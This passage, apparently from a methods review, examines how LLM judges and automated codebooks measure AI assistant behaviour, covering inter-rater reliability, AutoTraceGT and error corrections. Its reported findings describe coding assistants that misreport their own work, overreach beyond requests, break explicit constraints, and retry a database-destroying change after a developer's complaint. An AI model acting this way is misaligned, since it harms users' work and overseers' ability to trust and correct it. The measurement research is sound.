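Tang and colleagues report the first two columns of figures. Their averages, 0.78 and 0.82, measure different things. The first compares two individuals, and the second compares the judge model with an answer that two people had discussed, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model did better than the people. The last column is a fairer comparison. If two people agree on 65% of causes, and discussion settles each remaining case in favour of one of them, the average person matches the gold set in 65% plus half of 35%, or about 83%. This somewhat overstates how well people do, because their own labels went into the gold set. By this standard, the judge model came close to a person on the form of a breakdown and what it damaged, but was well behind on cause and further behind on severity.

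The weak result for severity undermines one of the paper's main findings, that 90.5% of breakdowns only wasted effort or reduced trust and damaged nothing. If the judge model chose that label for about 90 of the 100 test cases but matched the gold set on only 64, the researchers can have chosen it for at most about 74. The true share is therefore probably well below 90.5%. The accuracy figure does not show how the researchers labeled the other cases, but some may be real damage. When the team reran the pipeline on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, it differed from the original judge, GPT-5.4, mainly on whether a breakdown had caused reversible damage or only wasted effort, and on whether a resolution was visible. GPT-5.4 was the more conservative model.

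The high score for whether anyone resolved the breakdown is also weak evidence that the model can apply this code. The answer is "unknown" for about nine breakdowns in ten, so a model that always gave that answer would score around 0.9.

### What the labels show about coding assistants

Because a breakdown can have several forms, the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Form of breakdown | All sessions | In a code editor | From the command line |
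|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misreads what the developer wants | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreports its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Writes faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnoses the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Does more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Issues a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

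The judge model was reasonably accurate at identifying the form of a breakdown, so the broad ranking is probably sound, at least for breakdowns that developers complained about. The causes are less informative, because the cause given for 74% of the broken constraints is "instruction-following failure", which only restates that the model broke a constraint.

Editor sessions had 0.132 breakdowns per developer message, compared with 0.051 in command-line sessions. But command-line breakdowns more often reached beyond the code at hand, for example to a live website or the wrong branch of a project. Tang and colleagues also point out that the two groups used different assistants for different work. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean command-line assistants are safer. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall number of breakdowns per message fell, while broken constraints and false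 reports made up a growing share of the breakdowns that still occurred.

Overreach, the form in which the assistant does more than the developer asked, is broader than agent takeover. An assistant that rewrites a module nobody mentioned has overreached, but it takes over only if the developer was working on the module or had claimed it. Tang and colleagues found that assistants commonly overreach by treating a question as permission to change the code, or a narrow task as permission to make wider changes. Developers themselves resolved 13% of the overreaches that were visibly resolved, the highest share for any form. The researchers suggest that undoing excess work is easier than explaining to the assistant how to undo it.

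Tang and colleagues conclude that safety depends on developers' oversight, since 91% of visible resolutions came only after the developer objected. This figure is weak evidence for their conclusion because the data leave out mistakes that an assistant fixes before anyone complains, and only 9% of breakdowns had a visible resolution.

One of the paper's examples shows why a study of assistance would need different codes. A developer wanted to let users log in without passwords. The assistant changed the user database's configuration, which destroyed existing data, and the developer complained furiously. The assistant then attempted another change that would have deleted the database again. The judge model labelled this a broken constraint. That code requires an instruction stated literally in the quotations, but the record describes the constraint as one the assistant should have inferred.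 A code for ignored corrections would cover the second attempt, because it came after the complaint.

### A good overall score with a weak code inside

In a study of a care assistant for older people, the score for the whole codebook concealed a problem with the most important code. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, had 80 people aged 65 or over talk to an assistant called ARC for three days. ARC led six kinds of session, from checking people's mood to planning exercise, each with its own protocol. In a mood check, for example, ARC was only supposed to ask questions. If it started giving advice on coping, the coders marked *drift*, a departure from the protocol. They marked a return to the protocol as *recovery*.

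Three annotators coded 60 sessions, and the first author settled the final labels. The team then gave GPT-5.4-mini the coding manual, the protocol and four labelled sessions of each kind as worked examples, and tested it on the other 36 sessions. The model's agreement with the final labels was κ = 0.70 across all codes together.

The team also ran an independent audit in which a co-author who had not worked on the earlier labels coded 12 new sessions without seeing the model's labels, then reviewed disagreements with the first author, who had not seen them either. The model did well on whether ARC had delivered the required parts of a session. Its agreement with the human coders, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for the share of structural parts delivered and 0.74 for the parts based on clinical evidence.

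The human annotators marked 30 turns as drift. The model marked only 15 of these and no other turns, so its recall was 50% and its precision was 100% in this small sample.

Doubling the published drift rate, 10.5% of ARC's turns, to make up for the missed half would be unsafe because the model did not consistently undercount drift. Its drift rate was on average 2 percentage points higher than the people's in the 36 test sessions, but 9 points lower in the audit. Agreement on how much each of the 36 sessions drifted was only 0.22. Viranda and colleagues therefore treat all their results on drift as exploratory.

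Two of the team's other decisions are worth copying. They excluded the sessions used as worked examples from the results, since the model had been given the right answers for those. GPT-5.4-mini had also labelled single turns and separately listed where each departure began and ended, and the two often didn't match. The team kept the turn labels and defined an event as an unbroken run of drift turns, which a program can identify the same way every time.

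### Three models that vote

Some researchers use several judge models and take a majority vote. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to study people who solved a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with a chat assistant and then played similar puzzles alone. In Othello, people who more often explained their own thinking did better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who more often asked for the move did worse (−0.22).

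Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 each labelled every message. One researcher then labelled 150 of the players' messages and 50 of the assistant's replies without seeing the models' labels. The table gives κ for four of the codes.

| Code | The three models with one another | The majority vote with the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Player asks for the solution | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.94 |
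| Player thinks aloud | 0.75 to 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Assistant gives the best move | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Assistant describes the board | 0.70 | 0.51 |

The models agreed with one another more than with the researcher on the codes for thinking aloud and describing the board. High agreement between models is therefore a poor substitute for checking the models' coding against people's. Models may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same surface features of a message or lack the same context.

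A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that three judge models are each right 80% of the time on a yes/no code. If their errors are independent, the majority is right in 89.6% of cases:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If three models are each right in 80% of cases and always make the same errors, their majority vote is also right in only 80% of cases, even though they agree perfectly. Complete agreement could therefore mean that all three are very accurate or that two of them add no information.

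A single judge can also be consistent but wrong. Li and colleagues used a fixed grammatical rule to decide whether a player's message looked back at an earlier move, ahead to the next one or at the current position. The rule always gives the same answer for the same message, but its agreement with the researcher was only 0.22 for messages about the current position. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an exam question for which the grading model relied on its own wrong answer and rejected the correct one in all 18 trials.

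The researcher's coding was not fully reliable either. The researcher's threshold for thinking aloud shifted after a pause partway through the 150 messages, so the researcher had to recode the first 65. The two codings of the same messages agreed with a κ of only 0.40 on thinking aloud, compared with 0.84 or more on every other code. The codebook needs a clearer rule for what counts as thinking aloud, because a better judge model would not fix this inconsistency.

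Disagreement between models is useful for finding labels that a researcher might dispute. The models agreed unanimously on whether the reply described the board in 34 of the 50 assistant replies, and the researcher disagreed with them on three of these. The models split on the other 16, and the researcher disagreed with the majority on nine. Someone who reread only the 16 split cases would have found nine of the 12 disagreements. The other three are a reason to check some unanimous cases as well.

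### A judge tuned on its own test

Shi and colleagues ran AI agents on tasks from 54 benchmarks to learn why the best agents failed. People first labelled a sample of failed runs, with a pooled agreement (κ) of 0.66. The main text reports 200 runs and two annotators, but the appendix reports 182 runs and two panels of three. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then agreed with the gold set at a κ of 0.51 and labelled 6,028 runs.

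The gap between 0.66 and 0.51 probably understates how far the judge model fell short. According to the appendix, the 0.66 for people covers 18 codes, but the team then dropped the six with the poorest agreement, so the model applied only the 12 more reliable ones. The team also adjusted the codes' wording over 14 rounds to make the model's labels fit the gold set, and measured agreement on that same set, so the wording may fit the quirks of those runs.

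Shi and colleagues counted a code as present in the gold set if any annotator had marked it. This keeps failures that only one careful reader noticed, but it also keeps every label that one person applied too freely. The judge model could give at most three codes per run, so it may have lost points for leaving out labels that most of the annotators would have rejected.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also labelled its own failures, along with those of two other models. Nothing in the study shows that it favoured itself, but a pooled κ cannot rule this out.

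From the 14 rounds, the team did learn to change one code at a time when writing prompts, because tightening the code for false claims of success had moved cases into a neighbouring code for unverified claims. Asking a separate yes/no question for each code worked worse than giving the model all 12 codes at once. With separate questions, the model tended to answer "no" to everything.

Tang and colleagues had similar trouble when they split their prompt to label each aspect of a breakdown separately instead of all together. The form label changed in 25% of 500 breakdowns and the cause label in 39%. The prompt is part of the measuring instrument, so researchers should freeze it before the final test and publish it with the results.

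### Did the repair work?

Identifying an ignored correction depends mainly on what happened after the person objected. Judge models have a poor record of determining this, though the evidence is indirect.

Pitre and colleagues had GPT-5.4-nano label failed debates between language models. The model first summarised a debate, then wrote three to eight short tags with evidence, and then assigned each tag to a category or left it unassigned. This pipeline matched the labels that people had settled on about as well as the annotators matched one another. Its F1 against those labels was 0.91 for the broad categories and 0.84 for the finer ones. The annotators' agreement was 0.82 and 0.73 on a stricter scale, which converts to roughly 0.90 and 0.84.

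Part of that score is easy to get, however, because the pipeline found a failure to recover from or correct an error in 94.9% of the failed debates. A model that always assigned this category would seldom be wrong, even if it could not tell a successful repair from a failed one.

In a separate test, a language model had to predict after each round of a debate whether the group would start to fail at recovering from a disagreement in the next round. Its warnings were right for 52% of debates, slightly worse than never giving a warning (55%). A small statistical model was right for 58%, although it never saw the text and used only patterns such as how often the agents changed their answers. This suggests that the record of who changed what contains information about repair that a model reading the conversation does not use well. It doesn't show that a judge model would mislabel a finished repair,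 because predicting a failure is harder than recognising one afterwards.

Other studies give little reassurance. Viranda and colleagues had a code for recovery, but the model applied it so rarely that they could not use the results. In Tang and colleagues' rerun, one of the main disagreements between the two models was whether a resolution was visible at all.

The safest approach is to give the model a smaller question. To code an ignored correction, a judge model can quote the message in which the person objects. A program can then list the assistant's next ten actions, and the model only has to determine whether any of them complied. In the building game, the program could also check whether the assistant put the block back, since the log records this.

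### How to check a judge model

A sensible procedure has five steps.

1. **Build a gold set.** At least two people label a sample without seeing the model's output, then settle their differences. They keep "cannot determine" as a valid answer, so that a model loses points for guessing. The sample includes extra episodes in which a rare code is likely.
2. **Hold some of it back.** The team uses one part of the gold set for worked examples and for improving the prompt. It uses the other part once, after freezing the prompt, and reports precision and recall for each code and each assistant. Episodes from one person should all go into the same part, or the test will contain situations that the model has already seen.
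3. **Require quotations.** The model gives the exact words or log entries behind every label, and a program checks that they exist. This catches invented evidence but not bad interpretation, so a second pass then decides whether the evidence supports the label. Codes for something that did not happen need more than a quotation. For an ignored correction, the evidence has to include everything the assistant did within the time allowed.
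4. **Send uncertain cases to people.** These include split votes, "cannot determine" labels and every candidate for a rare but serious code. People should also read a random sample of the cases in which the model seemed certain, including episodes in which it found nothing.
5. **Repeat the test when the model changes.** A new version of the same model counts as a change.

An invented example shows why the second step asks for precision and recall. A judge model reads 1,000 episodes and marks obstruction in 60. People read all 60 and confirm 48, so precision is 80%. They also read 100 of the other 940 at random and find obstruction in three, which suggests that the model missed about 28. Recall is therefore about 48 out of 76, or 63%. The model's overall accuracy is still 96%, because most episodes contain no obstruction and it was right about nearly all of those. A model that never marked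 obstruction would have an accuracy of about 92%. (The estimate of 28 is rough, because it rests on only three cases. With reliable error rates, researchers can also correct their final counts.)

The fifth step matters most in long studies, because providers replace their models often. If a team switches to a stricter judge model halfway through, the assistant can seem to have gotten worse even if it hasn't changed. Tang and colleagues' rerun with Claude Opus 4.8 is a good template, because it tested the two jobs separately. On the 500 sessions, the new model found 362 valid breakdowns and GPT-5.4 found 340. The two models may have found different breakdowns despite the similar totals, so a team should also count how many both models found.

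The researchers then had both models label the same fixed set of breakdowns, so differences in which breakdowns they had found could not affect the comparison. The two models chose the same cause in 60% of cases and the same severity in 68%, slightly less often than the two people had. The rerun was much less informative for rare codes. Tang and colleagues report that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% with either model, but the rate in the main study was 0.07%. Two judges' rates could differ by a factor of more than twenty and both stay below 2%, so people need to read every such case.

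## Can a language model write the codebook?

A judge model applies codes that people have defined. Some researchers also have a model derive the codes from the recordings, but early results were poor. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4 wrote codes for qualitative data. Only 31% matched the codes people had written, and reviewers judged 42% unreasonable. Newer systems find far more plausible categories, but the most thorough test of such a system has little to do with how an assistant treats a person.

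### How AutoTraceGT works

In August 2026, *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* introduced AutoTraceGT, a system that automates the steps of grounded theory. It has four components, each a language model with its own prompt, and reads trajectories in batches of 30.

1. The open coder reads one trajectory at a time, in chunks of 50 messages, and carries a short memo from each chunk to the next. For each stretch of behaviour it records a code of two to five words, the span of steps and a word-for-word quotation. The prompt asks for the kind of behaviour instead of the action, so "re-examines same ground without advancing" is a good code and "requests directory listing repeatedly" is a bad one.
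2. The axial coder groups the batch's codes into categories. Each has a definition, links to the supporting records, and a tag showing whether those came from successful runs, failed runs or both.
3. The manager compares each new category with the codebook so far and adds it, merges it into an existing category, splits a category or flags a problem. Its instructions favour merging, and it logs a reason for every decision.
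4. When few new categories are appearing, the last component chooses a core category and writes a theory of why runs fail.

Let $A_t$ be the number of categories the manager adds in round $t$, and $M_t$ the number of all its actions in that round. The rule for stopping is:

$$r_t = \frac{A_t}{M_t}, \qquad \text{stop at the first } t \ge 2 \text{ with } r_{t-1} < 0.2 \text{ and } r_t < 0.2$$

(The paper's formal definition compares the bare count $A_t$ with the threshold, but its settings and results use a rate.)

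Suppose a researcher runs the system on 2,000 episodes of the building game. In one episode, the open coder writes "undoes freshly placed work" for steps 215 to 225 and quotes the log entry for the broken plank. The axial coder groups this with similar codes from other episodes, and the manager adds the category. The whole invented run might go like this:

| Round | Episodes read so far | Added | Merged | Flagged | Add rate |
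|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 60 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 90 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 120 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.13 |

The system stops after round 4 with 13 categories. In round 3, the manager merged "finishes the player's row" into "builds ahead of the player" because in both, the assistant places correct blocks that the player would have placed later. The merge followed the manager's instructions, but the codebook no longer separates agent takeover from ordinary help.

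The run also stopped while each batch was still producing a new category. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes a stricter rule for interviews. It divides the number of new themes in the latest two or three interviews by the number of themes in the first four to six, and accepts saturation at 5% or at zero. If we compare the last two batches of the invented run with the first, the result is 2/8, or 25%, so coding would continue.

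AutoTraceGT's real runs usually ended with an add rate well below the threshold. In 9 of 12 runs on software engineering tasks, the final rate was under 0.10. But when the team required a rate below 0.10, one model had to read seven more batches on average. Neither rule protects against missing rare behaviour. Something that happens in 1% of episodes has a 30% chance of not appearing in 120 random ones.

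The team also checked whether the preference for merging made the system stop. In a rerun that gave adding and merging equal weight, the average add rate hardly changed (0.129 instead of 0.125), but the codebook had 26 categories instead of 20. The preference therefore affects how fine the codes are, which is what matters in a case like the player's row.

### Comparison with human lists

The team tested AutoTraceGT on six collections of runs. Three of them, with 5,980 runs in all, cover customer service (τ-bench), web browsing and software engineering, and record only success or failure. The other three contain 200 failed runs. Experts had already compiled lists of failure types for these runs and explained what went wrong in each one. GPT-5-mini built a codebook for each of these three collections, and GPT-5 judged which categories in each codebook matched a failure type on the experts'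 list.

| Benchmark | Agent's task | Recall: experts' categories that the codebook covers | Precision: codebook categories that the experts' list covers | Experts' explanations matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks in a simulated home | 75.0% | 60.0% | 82.4% |
| GAIA | Questions that need research | 73.7% | 63.2% | 58.0% |
| WebShop | Finding products in an online shop | 90.9% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

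These percentages are best read as approximate, because some cannot be calculated from the category counts printed beside them. For example, the 90.9% recall for WebShop is 10 out of 11, but the experts' list has 10 categories.

In a simpler method, the same model read as many runs as fitted into one prompt and wrote a codebook in one go. This method had a recall of 55% to 64% and also matched fewer of the explanations on all three benchmarks. Working in rounds therefore seems to help, though part of the gain may come from reading more runs and writing more categories.

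GPT-5 judged the matches, so the team had two graduate students label 100 pairs of categories without seeing its decisions. The students' agreement with GPT-5 (κ) was 0.66 and 0.76, and their agreement with each other was 0.74. In eight cases the students agreed with each other but not with GPT-5, and in seven of those they found a match that it had rejected. The recall figures are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. The students compared only category definitions, so this check does not test the last column of the table.

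Low precision is not necessarily a fault, since a category with no counterpart in the experts' codebook may be one they missed. An example from ALFWorld is "noncompliant inaction", in which the agent takes no permitted action although the task requires one. The experts had codes for invalid and impossible actions, but both apply only when the agent tries to do something. On GAIA, the system found agents that announced a change of plan and then carried on as before. A similar failure in a study of assistance would be an agent that acknowledges a correction but doesn't change its behavior.

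The students reviewed all 17 unmatched categories, judged that every one described real behaviour, and agreed that 14 were related to failure. But they read the system's memos alongside the excerpts, which could have persuaded them. A harder test would have mixed in invented categories to see whether the students rejected them.

### Nobody to obstruct

The experts' lists come from *AgentDebug*, which classifies failures of memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system. In ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, the agent receives a task and works alone. Nobody starts a row of blocks for it to finish or tells it to stop, so AutoTraceGT's recall of 90.9% is not evidence that it would discover obstruction or ignored corrections.

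τ-bench comes closer, because the agent there talks to a simulated customer. AutoTraceGT did find a relevant pattern in these runs. Agents tended to succeed when they obtained the customer's consent and reconciled the records before acting, and to fail when they discovered a payment problem late. But τ-bench has no experts' list, so nobody can say what share of the important categories the system found.

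The team ran one test on τ-bench that allows a comparison. They used codebooks to label the first half of each run, then trained a classifier to predict from the labels whether the run would fail. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On τ-bench, a codebook that a model had written from a few example runs gave better predictions than AutoTraceGT's with all four models tested. On the web and software tasks, AutoTraceGT's codebook did better in seven of eight comparisons. Combining the two codebooks usually worked best. Predicting failure differs from describing how an assistant treats someone, but the τ-bench result gives no reason to expect AutoTraceGT's advantage to carry over to conversations.

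The prompts would also need changing. The axial coder receives each run's outcome, and the final prompt is for explaining why runs fail, but a run doesn't count as a failure just because the assistant breaks ten of the player's blocks and repairs them. A researcher studying assistance would do better to hide the outcome and have the open coder record whose work each action affected.

### Stable codebooks and shared habits

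AutoTraceGT's codebooks are fairly reproducible. The team tested it three times with each combination of four models and three collections of agent runs, using different runs each time. They compared the codebooks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts' numerical representations point in the same direction. Pairs of codebooks from the same model and collection had an average similarity of 0.923, while other pairs had a median of 0.791.

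This measure compares the average of all the categories in each codebook, so one missing category barely changes it. The rerun with 26 categories instead of 20 still had a similarity of 0.957 to the original. A codebook that lacked a code for ignored corrections could score as almost identical to one that had it.

All four models also came from OpenAI. A trial with Google's Gemini 3 Flash on the software tasks reached the stopping point too, but with a median of 11 categories, compared with 20 in GPT-5-mini's main codebook. Using several model families is a sensible precaution, and *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* used models from five families as its open coders. However, using different families may add less independence than it seems to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better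 of two responses. The models were right in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing between responses is a simpler task than writing categories, so the figure itself may not transfer.

Models also differ in what they code. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, gave eight models the same 15 interviews on each of six workplace topics. GPT-4.1 wrote 15.0 codes per topic on average and DeepSeek v4-pro wrote 25.0. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for working hours, recovery time and stress, among others, while GPT-4.1 had one for switching between tasks. The models also varied in which codes they gave an ordered scale. For interviews on employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave one to 15 of its 16 codes and DeepSeek to none of its 27. A study that coded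 obstruction without an ordered scale could not report its severity.

Each model then coded all the interviews with its own codebook, and did so consistently. Agreement between repeated runs (α) averaged 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the model. But a model can apply a codebook consistently even if the codebook leaves out something another model would have kept. Tamme and colleagues had each model write only one codebook per topic, so some of the differences between codebooks may be due to chance. They also had no human codebook for comparison.

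### When people have the last word

In other studies, a model proposes categories and people decide on them. For *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), people inspected failed plans while a model clustered and summarised them. After further checks, people settled on six types of error. One type, misunderstanding the user's intent, is close to a misread goal.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) describes the process in more detail. In the study's game, two language models share a limited supply of resources, and each has private projects that need particular combinations of them. The models exchange up to five messages each and then buy at the same time. If their combined requests for a resource exceed the supply, both get nothing. A model read the games and proposed names for the patterns it saw, and the team merged names with similar meanings. Human reviewers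 then reduced the candidates to five core labels, such as "agreement abandonment", and three tags for features such as appeals to fairness. The finished rubric has a definition, inclusion and exclusion rules, and an example for each label and tag.

The rules contain choices that the recordings could not have settled. Even a statement as tentative as "leaning toward" a resource counts as a commitment if the partner could reasonably plan around it. In the paper's example, an agent says it is leaning toward fiber, buys mostly silicon, and receives the label for abandoning an agreement. Another researcher might say that the agent never promised anything, but because the rule is written down, researchers can at least debate it.

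Human review did not remove every problem. Under the rubric, a split that both agents agree to and carry out does not count as "coordination withdrawal", yet the paper illustrates the label with a game excerpt in which a pair agrees to take five stones each. The least reliable label was "misalignment recovery", the one most like a code for corrections. It requires one agent to correct a misunderstanding and the correction to improve their shared understanding. In 40 test rounds, human annotation found it in 15% and the judge model in 40%, with a κ of 0.30.

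### Who should define the codes?

The practical case for full automation is strong. A complete codebook for the software tasks cost $1.91 with GPT-5-mini. Having a human coder read the same six batches would cost about $600, under AutoTraceGT's assumptions of eight minutes per run and $25 an hour. AutoTraceGT also keeps a more detailed record than most human teams would. Its log shows, for example, that ten later proposals were merged into the category for failed code edits, with a reason for each, as the category's supporting examples grew from 9 to 84. A model that starts without a list of categories may also notice behaviour that experts did not think to include.

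*We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a letter from 419 researchers in 32 countries, presents the strongest opposition. The signatories argue that reflexive analysis requires a subjective, positioned researcher who examines their own part in the interpretation, and they also object on social and environmental grounds. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) replies that whether a model's analysis comes close enough to a human analyst's is an empirical question. De Paoli also faults an earlier test in which Microsoft Copilot invented seven of the eight quotations it gave for one set of interviews. The testers had asked Copilot to do every step of the analysis on all the material in a single prompt. AutoTraceGT's design avoids putting the whole analysis in one prompt.

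The letter's methodological argument is about reflexive research, so it does not rule out having a model draft a codebook that coders will test for agreement. De Paoli's standard works well for descriptive codes, such as whether an assistant broke a block the player had just placed, because a model's answer can be compared with a person's. It works less well for deciding which conduct wrongs the person being helped, because human analysts disagree about that themselves, and matching one of them would not settle the question.

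A model's own norms are also harder to catch when the model writes the codebook. When GPT-5.4 faulted coding assistants for editing files without asking, Tang and colleagues could reject those records because their codebook required an objection from the developer. If the model had written the codebook, it might have included "edits without asking" as a code, and coders could have agreed on it perfectly. The paper on AutoTraceGT itself advises treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

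A model can propose categories and supply examples, but people should approve each definition and read the log of merges, because distinctions such as that between help and takeover disappear when categories are merged. These reviewers should include people whom the assistants have helped. Descriptions and verdicts should also have separate codes. For example, a model can supply the description "changed the code after a question", but the developer who asked the question should say whether the change was welcome.

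## Can coded episodes show which assistant is better?

If researchers plan a study as a comparison, they can use labels to show that one assistant obstructs people less often than another, or ignores fewer of their corrections. Which assistant is better also depends on how much each behaviour matters to the people it affects.

### The same people and the same tasks

In the best design, every participant works with every assistant on the same or closely matched tasks, in an order that varies from person to person. Otherwise, an assistant that gets more patient participants will seem to need fewer corrections. Relabelling the recordings helps keep coders from knowing which assistant they are judging. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), which evaluates language models as emotional companions, called the systems "Model A" and "Model B" in the transcripts that external evaluators scored.

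For each participant, the researcher averages the number of coded events over all the episodes with assistant A, does the same for B, and takes the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an average difference for two language models that answer the same questions. The formula works in the same way with $n$ people in place of questions:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}}$$

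Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are one person's averages with assistants A and B. The covariance is positive if people who meet many obstructions with A also tend to meet many with B, and a positive covariance makes the comparison more precise.

Suppose 20 people play five games with each assistant and average 0.9 obstructions per game with A and 0.6 with B. The standard deviation across people is 0.6 for both assistants, and the correlation between a person's two averages is 0.5. The difference of 0.3 then has a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.58. If 40 people each played with only one assistant, 20 for each, there would be no covariance between paired averages to subtract. The interval would then run from −0.08 to 0.68, which includes zero, so the researcher could no longer rule out that the assistants are equal.

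Averaging within each person first also accounts for the similarity between one person's games. Ignoring such similarity can make a result look more precise than it is. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 when Miller accounted for the shared passages. If people have played different numbers of games, the researcher can repeatedly resample people, keeping each person's games together, and see how much the difference between assistants varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this method. For three or more assistants, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a mixed-effects model, which could give each person their own baseline.

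Testing more codes raises the chance of a false finding. If two assistants are identical and a researcher tests four independent codes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference is about 19%. Researchers should correct for all the tests they ran, including those they do not report.

A weakness of this design is that someone who learns from assistant A that corrections are useless may stop correcting B. As a check, the researcher can compare only the first assistant each person used, although this gives up the extra precision.

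### Per correction or per session?

Even a well-run comparison can give opposite answers depending on what the researcher divides by. In this invented example, both assistants have 20 sessions:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 10 | 40 |
| Ignored corrections | 3 | 8 |
| Ignored per correction | 30% | 20% |
| Ignored per session | 0.15 | 0.40 |

B responds better when somebody corrects it, but people meet an ignored correction more often when they work with B. Both statements are true, because the rate per session is a product:

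$$\frac{\text{ignored}}{\text{sessions}} = \frac{\text{corrections}}{\text{sessions}} \times \frac{\text{ignored}}{\text{corrections}}$$

For A this is 0.5 × 0.30, and for B it is 2 × 0.20. A developer who wants to improve how an assistant handles corrections needs the rate per correction. Somebody choosing an assistant for daily work will care more about the rate per session, but should also ask why people corrected B four times as often. B may make more mistakes, or people may have given up on correcting A. Counting each assistant's errors would help distinguish these explanations. In the building game, a program can count the wrong blocks and the share the player corrected.

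The example also contains too few events to support either ranking. Even if the corrections were independent, the exact 95% interval would be 7% to 65% for A's rate per correction and 9% to 36% for B's. If the two assistants ignored corrections equally often per session, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 8 would occur about 23% of the time.

The Overcooked study by Biswas and colleagues shows a similar reversal between two agents, FCP and HSP. In the kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, FCP failed to use 37% of the handovers that people started, the smallest share of four agents, and HSP failed to use 41%, the largest. Yet pairs with FCP averaged 7.06 handovers that contributed to a finished soup, clearly the fewest of the four, while pairs with HSP averaged 12.05.

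### When the judge model makes different errors

If a judge model assigns the labels, its errors carry through to the comparison. Two numbers describe them. *Sensitivity* is another name for recall, and *specificity* is the share of clean cases that the model correctly leaves unmarked. If the true rate is $\theta$, the model will on average report:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

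Solving for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a judge model marks obstruction in 12% of assistant A's episodes and 9% of B's, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The corrected rates are 0.07/0.75 = 9.3% and 0.04/0.75 = 5.3%. The observed rates are too high because most episodes have no obstruction, and wrongly marking even 5% of those produces many false alarms. In 1,000 of A's episodes, the model would correctly mark about 75 and wrongly mark about 45.

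Now suppose the specificity is 0.98 for B's episodes. B's corrected rate becomes 0.07/0.78 = 9.0%, and the gap shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.4. Such a difference in specificity is plausible, because a judge that labels editing files without asking as a fault, as Tang and colleagues' model did at first, would raise more false alarms about an assistant that seldom asks.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows with real data that a judge model's errors can reverse a comparison between two models. Judge models graded answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was more accurate by 4.8 percentage points, but one judge's raw grades put it behind by 12.7 points. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity made the error worse and put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points, with an interval that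 excluded zero by a wide margin. Estimating the judge's errors separately for each model removed most of the bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

The reason is the denominator of the correction, sensitivity + specificity − 1. It was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3, so the judge could hardly distinguish Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each system and the difference between systems, and weakening the claim if the judge is poor or the difference is large. In the obstruction example, the denominators are close, at 0.75 and 0.78, yet the correction removes nearly the whole gap. Researchers comparing rare behaviours therefore need to check the specificities directly.

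Sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the judge's labels and the human labels used to check it. Suppose the judge labels 1,000 of A's episodes, and people have checked it on 50 episodes with an obstruction and 200 clean episodes, meaning those without one. The interval around A's corrected rate of 9.3% runs from about 4% to 14%. More than half of the variance comes from the 200 clean episodes, because they determine the estimated false alarm rate. Having people check more clean episodes would narrow the interval more than having the judge label thousands of new episodes.

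### Combining a small human sample with many model labels

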